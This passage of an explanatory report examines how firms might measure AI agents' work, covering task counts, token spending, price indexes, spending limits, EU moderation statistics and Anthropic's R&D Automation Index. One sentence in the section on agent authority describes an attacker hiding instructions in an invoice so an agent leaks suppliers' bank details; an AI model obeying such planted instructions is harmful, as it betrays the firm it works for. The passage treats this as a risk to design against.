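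The count still has some uses. It comes from the logs of a single platform, so Salesforce can apply one rule to all its customers, whereas no one can do this for the agent totals of McKinsey and Prosus. If a customer's units fell by half and its set-up hadn't changed, its staff had probably stopped using the agents. Growth from 4 billion to 7.2 billion in one quarter is hard to explain without a real increase in use.

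Investors now have less information about whether that use is worth anything. Faisal (2026), in *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters*, points out that Salesforce gave no separate revenue figure for Agentforce in its December results and referred investors to the work units instead. Agentforce's recurring revenue had still been rising in the previous quarter, to over $1.5 billion a year. Salesforce may have had an innocent reason, such as that it now sells AI as part of most of its products, which makes the revenue hard to separate. But a count of tasks is a poor substitute for revenue if summarizing a file and settling a complaint each count as one task.

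### Paying only for results

A count might be more trustworthy if somebody had to pay for each unit. Sellers of customer service AI can charge per action or per resolved case. The buyer then has a reason to object if the number billed looks too high, so the bill can serve as an outside check on the count, as wage records do for headcount.

Charging per action does little to discourage splitting. At 10 cents an action, the parcel case would cost 70 cents with one address tool and 90 cents with three. The buyer would eventually notice and complain, but the seller would have no reason to reduce the number of steps before then.

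Charging per resolved case removes that problem, because the seller earns the same however many steps the agent takes. The dispute is then over what counts as "resolved". Suppose a retailer pays a vendor $1 per resolved case, and 1,000 customers contact the vendor's agent in a week. The agent passes 200 of them to the retailer's staff. Of the other 800, 300 confirm that their problem is solved and 500 leave without replying. Within a week, 150 of those 500 come back with the same problem.

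| When a case counts as resolved | Resolved cases | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| The agent didn't pass it to a person | 800 | $800 |
| The agent didn't pass it to a person, and the customer didn't come back within a week | 650 | $650 |
| The customer confirmed it | 300 | $300 |

The vendor would prefer to count 800 and the retailer would prefer to pay for 300. The true number is probably between 300 and 650, since some of the 350 customers who left and never returned were satisfied and others gave up. Neither company can find out which customers were satisfied without asking them.

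The retailer may not care enough to ask. If a case costs $6 when its own staff handle it, then even on the vendor's definition it pays only $1.23 for each of the 650 customers who didn't come back. It does have good reason to insist on the one-week rule, because the 150 customers who came back cost it another $900 if staff take over their cases. But a customer who quietly gives up costs it nothing that week. She isn't a party to the contract, and neither the vendor nor the retailer has much incentive to count her case as a failure.

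Salesforce similarly says that agents handle 96% of its customer support cases autonomously, meaning no person stepped in. Like Klarna's two-minute conversations, that figure doesn't show whether the customers got what they needed.

Payment by result also affects which cases the agent takes on. A vendor that earns $1 whether its agent resolves a forgotten password or a disputed bill will want the agent to pass the disputed bills to the retailer's staff. The number of resolved cases may then go up while the staff's work gets harder.

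Bills and task counts don't always move together either. MarketBeat's *What Salesforce (CRM) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* reports that consumption of Flex Credits, which customers use to pay for certain Salesforce AI services, rose by nearly 150% in the quarter to October, while work units rose by 80%. Customers may have moved towards services that cost more credits, or many work units may come from features that don't use credits at all. Either way, an outsider can't use credit consumption to check the work unit count.

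Paying for results therefore makes a count more reliable to the extent that the buyer can check the results and loses money when they are bad. It also helps if the buyer rather than the vendor decides whether a case is resolved, for example by contacting a random sample of customers a week later. Most of the work agents do inside a firm has no outside buyer, so nobody disputes the count.

### More code than software

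Software development offers better evidence of how much a count of activity can differ from useful output, because developers' tools record every step. A developer saves work in batches called commits, proposes changes to the shared code in a pull request, and eventually publishes a release that people can use.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, with records of when they used AI tools. It follows developers before and after they start using a tool and compares them with similar developers, a method called a matched event study. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

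The increase was much smaller at later stages of development. MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, reports 50% more projects and 30% more releases. LeadDev, a trade publication, reports 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases. The release figures differ, but both are far below the 180% increase in commits. A firm that counted commits as completed tasks would report at least six times as much growth as one that counted releases.

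Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to people, who still have to do parts of the job that AI doesn't speed up. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the formula economists commonly use for this, with both kinds of effort weighted equally, output is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

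where A is AI effort, H is human effort and both start at 1. If AI effort grows to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, chosen for illustration, but they show how a large increase in activity can produce a small increase in output.

The comparison is limited because developers chose when to adopt AI tools, as they did at Anthropic, and matching can't fully correct for that. Releases also vary in size, so 30% more releases could contain more than 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of this in four large app marketplaces and found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage. New apps may need time to attract users, so usage could still rise.

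*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined a company that had set its developers a target of doubling their output. One would expect developers to game such a target, most easily by splitting each piece of work into several pull requests. The study found that at April 2026 levels of AI use, developers completed about 1.8 times as many pull requests as before. This rose to two times as many after about nine months with the tool.

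The developers don't seem to have raised their output by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. Smaller pull requests would contain fewer files and commits, but the numbers of both per pull request stayed the same, and the number of lines grew faster than the number of pull requests (about 2.2 times). The timing is also evidence against gaming the target. Output rose by only about 9% when the company announced it, and the main increase began when each developer started using AI.

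Some of the extra pull requests came from people working more. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. If pull requests had grown only in line with active days, they would have risen by 8%, so longer hours can account for at most a small part of the increase.

The value of the pull requests is harder to judge. The number that fixed bugs grew 2.6 times, and the number that added features grew 2.1 times. More fixes could mean that developers had time for old problems or that AI had created new ones. The researchers couldn't tell which because they had no records from the company's bug tracker, though developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a fix than with a feature. The researchers also sorted pull requests partly by title, and AI tools write more uniform titles than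 people do, which may have made fixes and features easier to recognize. The study covers only one company, so others with the same target may see more gaming.

### What a usable task count needs

These cases suggest that a task count can work if the firm sets the list of tasks in advance, assigns each one a size, checks the quality of the results, and records failures and the work people do to correct them.

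Suppose a firm's agents do three kinds of task. The firm decides in January that a refund is five times as much work as a change of address, and a disputed bill is 20 times as much. It uses those ratios all year.

| Task | Size | Completed in spring | Completed in autumn | Share wrong in autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change an address | 1 | 8,000 | 14,000 | 2% |
| Pay a refund | 5 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 10% |
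| Settle a disputed bill | 20 | 500 | 200 | 25% |
| **Total tasks** | | 10,000 | 15,200 | |
| **Total weighted by size** | | 25,500 | 23,000 | |

The plain count rose by 52%, but the agents did 10% less work, because they changed more addresses and settled fewer bills. Leaving out the tasks they got wrong lowers the autumn total to 21,220. The sizes measure only effort, so a wrongly paid $10 refund counts the same as a $10,000 one.

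A fixed list of tasks prevents the kind of splitting that turned one parcel into nine units. The firm gets credit for one disputed bill, however many tools or subagents it uses to handle it. The list has to define where each task starts and ends, or the firm could open a separate dispute for every line on the bill. A case that the customer reopens within a month also shouldn't count as a new one.

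The firm can estimate the share of tasks done wrong by checking a random sample. If someone examines 200 random refunds and finds that 20 were handled wrongly, the true share is probably between 6% and 14%. The checker shouldn't be the person who gets credit for a high count, or a second instance of the same model.

Firms can't assume that their ordinary review procedures will check completed tasks carefully. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined software projects from 224 organizations that develop AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The typical rate was 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of AI, although the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. Among "fleet operators", apparently developers who run many agents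 at once, the rate fell below 30%. The same group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before they had such tools, so part of the low rate has nothing to do with agents. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on all kinds of pull request. A merged pull request is therefore weaker evidence of a careful check than it was two years ago.

The record of failures should include the tasks that the agents gave up on. The autumn fall from 500 settled bills to 200 could mean that the agents tried 700 disputed bills and passed 500 to staff, or that customers disputed fewer bills. The staff's time should appear next to the count. If a change of address takes a person three minutes and the other tasks take proportionally longer, redoing the autumn's 430 mistakes from scratch would take 89 hours.

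Such a list goes out of date. By the following year the agents may also handle insurance claims, and refunds may be simpler. The firm can then count one quarter under both the old list and the new one, much as Salesforce restated its earlier quarter before comparing it with the latest.

It is less obvious how to compare two firms. A disputed phone bill and a disputed hospital bill take different amounts of work, and each firm would choose task sizes that suited its own agents. Companies in one industry could agree on a shared list of sizes for routine work such as invoices or address changes. For software or research, where almost every task is new, nobody has a list that would let outsiders add up the tasks.

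## Would spending be a better unit?

Spending can be totaled across firms even when the tasks their AI agents do can't be, because a hospital and a phone company both pay for tokens in money. Spending on tokens and computing is also the closest thing a firm has to a payroll for its AI. Deloitte's *Executive decisions shaping the value of the digital workforce*, a guide for senior managers, describes tokens as the payment that digital workers require.

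### A bill that somebody else can confirm

Like a payroll, a token bill leaves records outside the firm, because the supplier keeps a matching invoice and the bank records the payment.

Outsiders can collect spending figures without asking the firm. Ramp, a US corporate card and bill payment company, sees what more than 70,000 businesses spend on AI, according to its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* Kharazian reports in *Cracks in the AI Thesis* that the median firm spent $11.95 per employee in July 2026, the top 10% spent $650 and the top 1% spent $7,400. The firm with 120 people would have spent about $1,400 that month at the median rate and $888,000 at the top 1% rate. Nobody had to define an agent to get these numbers, though Ramp's customers may not be typical of US business.

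Deloitte goes further and calls every token both a unit of cost and a measure of AI work. The claim that tokens measure work is much weaker. If the firm whose agents complete 10,000 tasks a day uses 20,000 tokens per task, it uses 73 billion tokens a year. Ramp has published what businesses paid for several models in April 2026.

| Model | Price paid per million tokens | Yearly bill for the firm |
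|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | $0.07 | $5,110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.62 | $45,260 |
| GPT-5.5 | $1.42 | $103,660 |
| GPT-4o | $2.31 | $168,630 |

GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and is the oldest model in the table. If all four models could do the tasks, a firm still using it two years later would seem, measured by spending, to employ 33 times as much AI as a firm using the cheapest model. Wages don't measure work exactly either, but the pay of two clerks who do the same job rarely differs by a factor of 33.

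Paying for more reasoning doesn't reliably buy more finished work. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested coding agents on five software repairs at several levels of "thinking effort", which governs how much a model reasons. On four of the five, the agents nearly always succeeded at every level. The main exception was on one of those four, where agents given only the original bug report succeeded 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort. Better-structured instructions also raised success on that task to over 99%.

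### BNY's $3.8 billion

Readers usually can't find this spending in a firm's accounts. Picker and Shah report that BNY spent $3.8 billion on technology in 2025, about 19% of its revenue and the highest share among its large-bank peers. That total presumably covers programmers' wages, data centers, security and ordinary software as well as AI. Dividing it by the bank's 134 digital employees gives about $28 million each, which is not what one of them costs.

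Suppose BNY's agents used $20 million worth of tokens in 2025, or about 0.5% of the technology budget. If the bank tripled its use of agents at the same prices, the budget would grow by about 1%. Nobody outside the bank could tell from the budget whether the increase came from agents or from a pay rise for the programmers.

AI costs are also spread across a firm's accounts. Tokens the firm buys as it goes are a running cost, often recorded under cloud services or software. Servers it owns are an asset, and the people who build and supervise agents are on the ordinary payroll. If a law firm uses AI to review BNY's contracts, BNY pays for the tokens as part of the law firm's fee. Deloitte advises finance chiefs to add "token consumption" as a separate cost line and to set a target cost for a standard task, so it evidently thinks most firms don't do this yet.

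### The same work for a tenth of the price

Even when a firm publishes its token spending every year, the figures are hard to compare because prices change. If a firm spends $1 million on tokens one year and the price then falls by 90%, the same workload costs $100,000 the next year. An outsider might conclude that the firm had largely stopped using AI, although its agents were checking as many invoices as before.

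Payrolls have this problem too, in a mild form, since wages typically move by a few percent a year. Economists deal with it by dividing the change in spending by the change in price:

change in work = change in spending ÷ change in price

In the example, spending and price both fall to 0.1 of their old level, and 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1, so the amount of work hasn't changed. This calculation requires a price index for AI, and published estimates of that index differ widely.

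Epoch AI picked levels of performance on standard tests and tracked how quickly the price of reaching each one fell. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. For other levels, the factor ranged from 9 to 900, and Epoch AI cautions that the fastest falls were recent and might not last. The price of matching GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling by a factor of 13 per year.

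*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used the same general approach and found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and by a factor of almost 32 for higher-performance models. It also reported that staying at the frontier keeps getting more expensive. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) similarly found that prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models. Prices of flagship models showed no clear trend, because models that reason before answering cost 31.5 times as much on average as models that don't.

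*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds something closer to an official price index. It matches 21,024 list prices with a capability score for each model and estimates how the price of a given amount of capability changed across the market. That price fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. A model that stayed on sale became only about 7% cheaper a year. The average list price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the whole decline came from new models that could do more for similar money. The decline came in bursts, and the index didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026.

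| What the estimate follows | Fall in one year | What $1 million of work costs a year later |
|---|---|---|
| The same model (Zhu) | 7% | $930,000 |
| Mid-tier models (Du) | 36% | $640,000 |
| A given capability, across the market (Zhu) | 40% | $600,000 |
| Economy models (Du) | 47% | $530,000 |
| A given level of performance (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5 to 10 times | $100,000 to $200,000 |
| Price of AI, September 2026 estimate (Epoch AI) | 13 times | $77,000 |
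| GPT-4's level on science questions (Epoch AI) | 40 times | $25,000 |

If a firm spent $1 million on agents in each of two years, they did about 7% more work in the second year by the top row's estimate and 40 times as much by the bottom row's. The estimates don't all contradict each other, because they cover different periods and different kinds of buyer. Some apply to a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, while the top row applies to one who never switches. Most firms are somewhere in between, so no published index will fit them well. A firm could instead calculate what a fixed sample of last year's tasks would cost at this year's prices with the models it now uses.

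### Price per token and price per task

Such a sample would also account for the number of tokens each task takes, which token prices leave out. The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used. If the price halves but a newer model reasons longer and uses three times as many tokens, the task costs 50% more.

It is still unclear whether this happens across the market. Zhu's first version, in August 2026, included a result on the price per completed task, but Zhu withdrew it in the November version. The paper had only one measurement of tokens per task, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. Of three ways to calculate the trend, two show a rise and one a fall, and all three are compatible with no change. Epoch AI's estimate of 13 times a year covers the cost of reaching a given level of performance by the cheapest route, including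 the choice of how long a model reasons. Zhu has task prices for only 14 of the 87 models used in that estimate, so the paper can't confirm or refute it.

The average price businesses pay per token can also fall because they switch to cheaper models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the average price per million tokens dropped 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, attributes this partly to price cuts, such as OpenAI's 80% cut to its GPT-5.6 Luna model, and partly to customers moving to cheaper models. The share of tokens going to the most advanced models fell from 53% in early August to 45% in September. A firm that adjusted its spending by the full 41% would count its own switch to simpler models as a discount. Ramp's separate average for April was 72 cents, which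 is hard to reconcile with $1.15 in March unless the two figures use different samples or weights.

### Work that leaves no token bill

List prices are a poor guide to what a firm pays. The Star-Telegram reports that businesses paid 62 cents per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026, against a list price of $3, and attributes the gap to caching, which lowers the rate for text the model has already processed. Large customers also negotiate discounts that they rarely disclose, so an outsider who knows what such a firm spent can't calculate how many tokens it bought.

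With a flat-fee subscription, spending doesn't depend on use. According to The Information, Microsoft charges businesses an extra $30 a month for the version of its Copilot assistant that works inside Office, and gives away some other Copilot features. At a flat fee, someone who opens Copilot twice a month costs as much as someone who uses it all day. Google has included its Gemini chatbot in its office software by default and slightly raised the price of the bundle. A firm that cancels its separate chatbot subscriptions and relies on Gemini would report lower AI spending, even if its staff used AI more.

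Firms that run models on their own hardware leave an even bigger gap, because they receive no invoice for tokens. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center, about the largest now operating, takes $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. If the owner spreads the building cost evenly over five years, the yearly cost is $8.5 billion. The same agents doing the same work could therefore be recorded at $8.5 billion a year, or at about a tenth of that if only running costs are counted. Counting cash payments would instead show a huge bill during construction and very little afterwards.

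Few firms own anything that large, but the same problem arises when a bank runs a free, downloadable model on servers it bought three years ago. Roytburg reports that only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp use open-source or Chinese models, which would make this gap small. However, Ramp's data comes from payments, and running a free model on old servers may not involve any.

Spending is hardest to use as a unit for AI developers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that presumably went to training new models or answering customers' requests, so the total is a poor measure of what the agents working for Anthropic's own staff cost. To isolate that cost, Anthropic would have to charge its own departments for tokens at a price it chose itself.

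### Counting chips instead of dollars

Unlike spending, a physical measure wouldn't change just because prices fell. A firm could report the number of AI chips it uses, the operations they can perform per second, or the electricity they draw. An inspector could count the chips much as she could count industrial robots.

The choice of unit still matters. Epoch AI found that the world's computing capacity, measured in simple arithmetic operations, grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold. Running agents also depends on how much memory the chips have and how fast they exchange data, both of which had improved in newer hardware. Counting only operations would have missed more than half of the growth in capacity for running agents.

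Capacity also differs from use. A firm with 100 chips that are busy 20% of the time gets less done than one with 50 chips that are busy 80% of the time. Better software can double the output of either firm without adding a chip, and some of the chips may be training models instead of doing work for the firm. Most firms own no AI chips. If a firm that rents its model by the token reported none, its use of AI would be missing from the record, and if it reported a share of its provider's chips, a statistician might count those chips twice.

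### When employees compete to use tokens

In 2026, people at several technology companies treated the number of tokens they used as an achievement. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that tracked more than 85,000 colleagues (Munis, 2026). It listed the top 250 users and gave out titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard".

Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each. The top user consumed 281 billion, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*. If that also covers 30 days, it comes to more than 100,000 tokens per second. Most of them were probably cached input, which is text the agents had already read. In the software repairs described in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, at low effort, cached input made up about 90% of the tokens but only 27% of the cost, while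 the model's output made up under 4% of the tokens but more than half of the cost. A ranking by tokens therefore mostly favors people whose agents reread long files.

This also makes Meta's bill hard to estimate. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, calculated a bill of $900 million at Anthropic's list prices and perhaps $100 million or more after discounts. At the average prices Ramp observed in March and April, the same tokens would have cost between $43 million and $69 million.

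Some of the usage was waste. The Decoder reports that some employees left agents running for hours to raise their numbers. Developers told The Pragmatic Engineer that people at the top of the ranking produced throwaway work, and one blamed several outages on careless AI-written code. These are individual accounts, and Meta doesn't appear to have published any measure of output before and after the leaderboard was introduced, so it may also have led some hesitant people to try useful tools. Meta shut the leaderboard down after a backlash on social media.

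Amazon also had a leaderboard. Fortune (2026) reported that the company told employees their token use wouldn't affect performance reviews, but several suspected that managers were watching it anyway, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools. At Salesforce, according to the newsletter article *Tokenmaxxing*, engineers had minimum targets for token spending and a desktop display of their usage that updated every fifteen minutes. If so, Salesforce was setting token targets for its own engineers around the same time it told investors that tokens measure talk instead of work.

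Developers at the company that set a target for pull requests don't seem to have gamed it much, probably in part because a colleague normally has to approve each one, while anyone can use up tokens by asking an agent to read the same files repeatedly. The supplier's invoice would not distinguish those wasted tokens from useful ones.

Enthusiasm for high token use faded within months. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that an engineer earning $500,000 should use $250,000 worth of tokens a year. By September, Roytburg reports, the top 1% of firms on Ramp were spending about a third of that rate per employee, and some companies had started steering staff towards cheaper models by default. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said she would like to stop counting tokens and charge business customers only for completed work. Customers' bills would depend on what they and OpenAI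 agree counts as completed.

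## Can a firm report the decisions and authority it gives to AI?

Tokens, tasks and agent-hours measure how much work an AI agent does, but not its authority, which is what it may do without a person's approval. An agent that checks 10,000 invoices a day and passes every one to a clerk has no authority over payments. One that pays the office rent once a month without approval does almost no work but has quite a lot of authority.

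### Two firms with 100 agents each

An agent's authority has at least five parts: the data it can read, the records it can change, the money it can move, the commitments it can make for the firm, and the other agents it can start. Two firms could each have 100 configured agents, with one firm's agents drafting letters for staff to send and the other's paying suppliers.

| | Drafting firm | Paying firm |
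|---|---|---|
| Data the agents can read | Documents that staff give them | Invoices, contracts and suppliers' bank details |
| Records they can change | None | Payment records |
| Money they can move | None | Up to $10,000 per payment |
| Commitments they can make | None | Agreements with suppliers on price and payment dates |
| Agents they can start | None | Up to five subagents each |
| Tasks completed per day | 20,000 | 500 |

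An auditor should worry more about the paying firm, even though the drafting firm's agents complete 40 times as many tasks. If one of the paying firm's agents mistakes a fraudster for a supplier, the firm could lose up to $10,000 before anyone checks the payment.

The parts of authority also need to be considered together. An agent that can read suppliers' bank details but can't send messages is fairly safe, and so is one that can send messages but can't read anything confidential. An agent that can do both could leak the details if an attacker hid instructions in an invoice. Two agents that share a folder could leak them together, even if each looks harmless alone.

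Even with a limit on each payment, an agent can commit the firm to a much larger sum. An agent with a $10,000 limit could agree to pay a supplier $5,000 a month for five years, a total of $300,000.

A firm has to report the five parts separately, because there is no common unit for adding reading 50,000 customer records to spending $10,000. Money is the easiest part to report because it is already measured in dollars, but even a dollar limit can be badly misleading.

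### One limit or a thousand

The number of instances is a poor measure of the amount of work, but it can greatly affect how much authority the agents have. If 1,000 instances of a payment agent share one credential with a limit of $100,000 a day, that is the most they can spend together, but if the limit applies to each instance, they can spend $100 million a day.

| Where the $100,000 daily limit applies | The most that 1,000 instances can spend in a day |
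|---|---|
| One credential that all of them share | $100,000 |
| Each of 20 team credentials | $2 million |
| Each instance | $100 million |

A firm could truthfully describe all three arrangements as "a limit of $100,000 a day", so it has to report the level at which the limit applies as well as the amount.

When a spending limit applies to each instance, the most a firm's agents can spend in a day depends on how many instances it starts that day, not how many run at once. The firm with 10,000 six-minute tasks a day has only about 42 instances running at any moment, but if each of the 10,000 instances it starts could spend $100,000, the day's maximum would be $1 billion. The maximum would be higher if agents could start subagents with their own limits. To prevent this, the firm can make subagents draw on the limit of the agent that started them, so that an agent with $100,000 could give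 five subagents $20,000 each.

Limits on single payments are a poor guide to an agent's authority too, although they work reasonably well for people. A clerk who approves an order every five minutes gets through 96 in an eight-hour day, so a limit of $10,000 per order keeps her daily total below $1 million. An agent that made one payment a second could spend $864 million in 24 hours under the same limit.

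A shared limit holds only if something keeps a running total. Suppose the instances have spent $95,000 of a $100,000 limit, and two of them check the balance at the same moment before making a $5,000 payment each. Both see $5,000 left and pay, which takes the total to $105,000. The payment system can avoid this by reserving the money before it releases a payment. A limit that the bank enforces is also more reliable than one that appears only in the agent's instructions, which the agent can misread or ignore.

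A limit is only the maximum that agents can spend without approval. Two firms could have the same limit of $100,000 a day, but one firm's agents might spend $90,000 on a normal day and the other's $300. Outsiders would need to know the amount spent without approval, as well as the limit, to tell these firms apart.

### Millions of decisions a day

A firm could also count the decisions its agents make. The European Union already collects records of decisions from online platforms under its Digital Services Act (DSA). When a platform removes a post, makes it less visible, stops paying its author or suspends an account for breaking the rules, it must normally give the user a statement of reasons. It must also send the statement, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023.

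Each statement describes the restriction, the facts behind it, and the law or platform rule that the user broke. The platform also marks whether software detected the content, and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. If software flags a photo of a counterfeit handbag and a moderator decides to remove it, the platform marks only the detection as automated.

The platform doesn't have to report how many AI systems it used, so it gains nothing by splitting one system into ten. The largest platforms must separately report how many people they assign to moderation, broken down by language. The law requires both the number of decisions the software made and the number of human moderators, and it doesn't convert the decisions into an equivalent number of moderators.

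The DSA exempts small platforms, using the definition of "small" in the European Commission's 2003 recommendation, which relies partly on staff numbers. A platform with 40 staff and a turnover of €8 million could let AI make all its moderation decisions and file nothing. It would lose the exemption only if the Commission designated it as a very large platform, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

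Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, analyzed 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days, or about 3.5 million a day. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023), in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, examined 156 million statements from two months and found that software detected and decided most of the cases.

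They also found that TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X. TikTok's users probably didn't break the rules 350 times as often. TikTok may have had stricter rules, searched harder for violations or reported its decisions more completely, and the totals alone don't show which of these explains the difference.

X reported that it used no automation, even though it has publicly described combining machine learning with human review. Trujillo and colleagues compared the database with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent, with X the worst case. They partly blamed the database's structure, which didn't fully suit what platforms had to report. Both studies cover the first few months, so the filings may have improved since. Researchers could find these faults only because every platform had to file in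 the same public format, and nobody could run a similar check on McKinsey's 25,000 agents.

### How often is the software wrong?

The DSA also requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these down by language, which is sensible because software that works well in English may do badly in Maltese. But the regulation itself gives no formula for calculating the indicators, so a platform can make its software look better by choosing an easier test.

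Platforms must also report how many users complained about decisions and how many decisions the platform reversed. Suppose software removes a million posts, 20,000 users complain, and the platform restores 8,000 of the posts. It reversed 40% of the challenged decisions but only 0.8% of all decisions. The true error rate could be well above 0.8%, because many users don't bother to complain, and far below 40%, because users who were treated unfairly are more likely to complain. The platform would learn more by having people check a random sample of the removals.

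A check of removals would still miss content that software wrongly leaves up. If software examines a threatening message and fails to remove it, the platform has restricted nobody, so it files no statement.

### What counts as one decision?

The DSA database avoids some of the problems with task counts because the law defines a decision by its effect on someone outside the firm. A removal counts the same whether the software took two steps or 200 to reach it.

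The definition still leaves platforms some choice over what they count. If a platform suspends an account with 500 posts, it has made one decision, but it could make 501 by also removing each post. The law also exempts deceptive commercial content sent in high volumes, so a platform that deletes a million spam messages may have nothing to report. If a platform changes how it classifies spam, its total could therefore change even if its software does the same things as before.

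A firm can count decisions in more than one way. When an AI agent pays an $8,000 invoice, it decides whether the supplier is genuine, whether the price matches the contract, when to pay, and from which account. The firm could count this as one decision or four. Similarly, a manager who approves 50 invoices with one click could be counted as making one decision or 50.

Anthropic uses the word "decision" for different things. The billion decisions that its monitor checked in August 2026 presumably include small steps such as opening a file, because the monitor examines every action before it takes effect. In a study of coding sessions, the company asked a model to list only the "meaningful" decisions, so it would make no sense to add the two totals.

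A firm could borrow the DSA's approach and count only decisions that affect someone outside the firm, such as a payment, a refused application or a signed contract. The payment agent would then make one decision per invoice, however the firm divides up the checking. But this rule would miss nearly everything agents do in research, where most choices affect nobody outside until the firm releases a product.

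### Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research

Anthropic has tried to measure how far AI directs the company's research and development. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Mint explains that at AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

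In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so Claude must have collaborated on at least 64% without leading it. Ghaffary reports that Claude leads 26% and collaborates on about 90%, but these figures must overlap because they total more than 100%. Anthropic found that no area it measured was at AL5.

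"Leads" may suggest more authority than Claude has. An agent at AL4 could plan and run an experiment but still need a person's permission to use more computing power, change the shared code or publish the result. The index measures how much of a task AI carries out and how closely people direct it, so a firm could raise its score without giving its agents any new permissions.

The index also needs a unit for the work. Suppose a lab has 100 tasks and Claude leads 26 of them. If a person would need one hour for each of those 26 tasks and five hours for each of the other 74, Claude leads 26% of the tasks but about 7% of the work measured in human hours.

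Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and had its own models rate them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. The records could also favor Claude, because an agent leaves a log of almost everything it does, while two researchers might choose the direction of a project over lunch and write nothing down.

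A constant bias of this kind couldn't explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, although a change in how staff document their work might explain part of it. The rise is probably real, but the 26% is comparable with another lab's figure only if both labs used the same kind of records and the same rating model, and divided work into tasks the same way.

The index is still more informative than the share of code AI writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. It also describes how engineers usually start by fixing a faulty button when told to, then work out for themselves why a network is slow, and eventually decide what their team should build next. A model could write all of a firm's code and still be at the first stage.

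Outside evaluators may eventually check the index. Anthropic plans to embed independent evaluators from several organizations to monitor measures such as this one, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It has already let METR study how much AI speeds up its research, a related but separate question. Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). According to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. That is compatible with the 26% if Claude mostly leads less important work.

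Readers can check only part of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could help other developers go faster. Firms that report how much authority they give to AI may face a similar conflict, because a detailed list of agents that can move money would also help thieves.

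### Who decides in 400,000 coding sessions?

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines control over work at a much smaller scale. It covers about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the user or Claude. It separated planning decisions, such as what to build and when the job is finished, from execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

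On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Reporting the two separately was wise because a combined figure would depend on how finely the model divides the work. Suppose a user makes 7 of 10 planning decisions and 2 of 10 execution decisions in a session, or 45% of the total. If the model describes the same coding in more detail and lists 90 execution decisions, of which the user makes 18, the user's share of the total falls to 25%.

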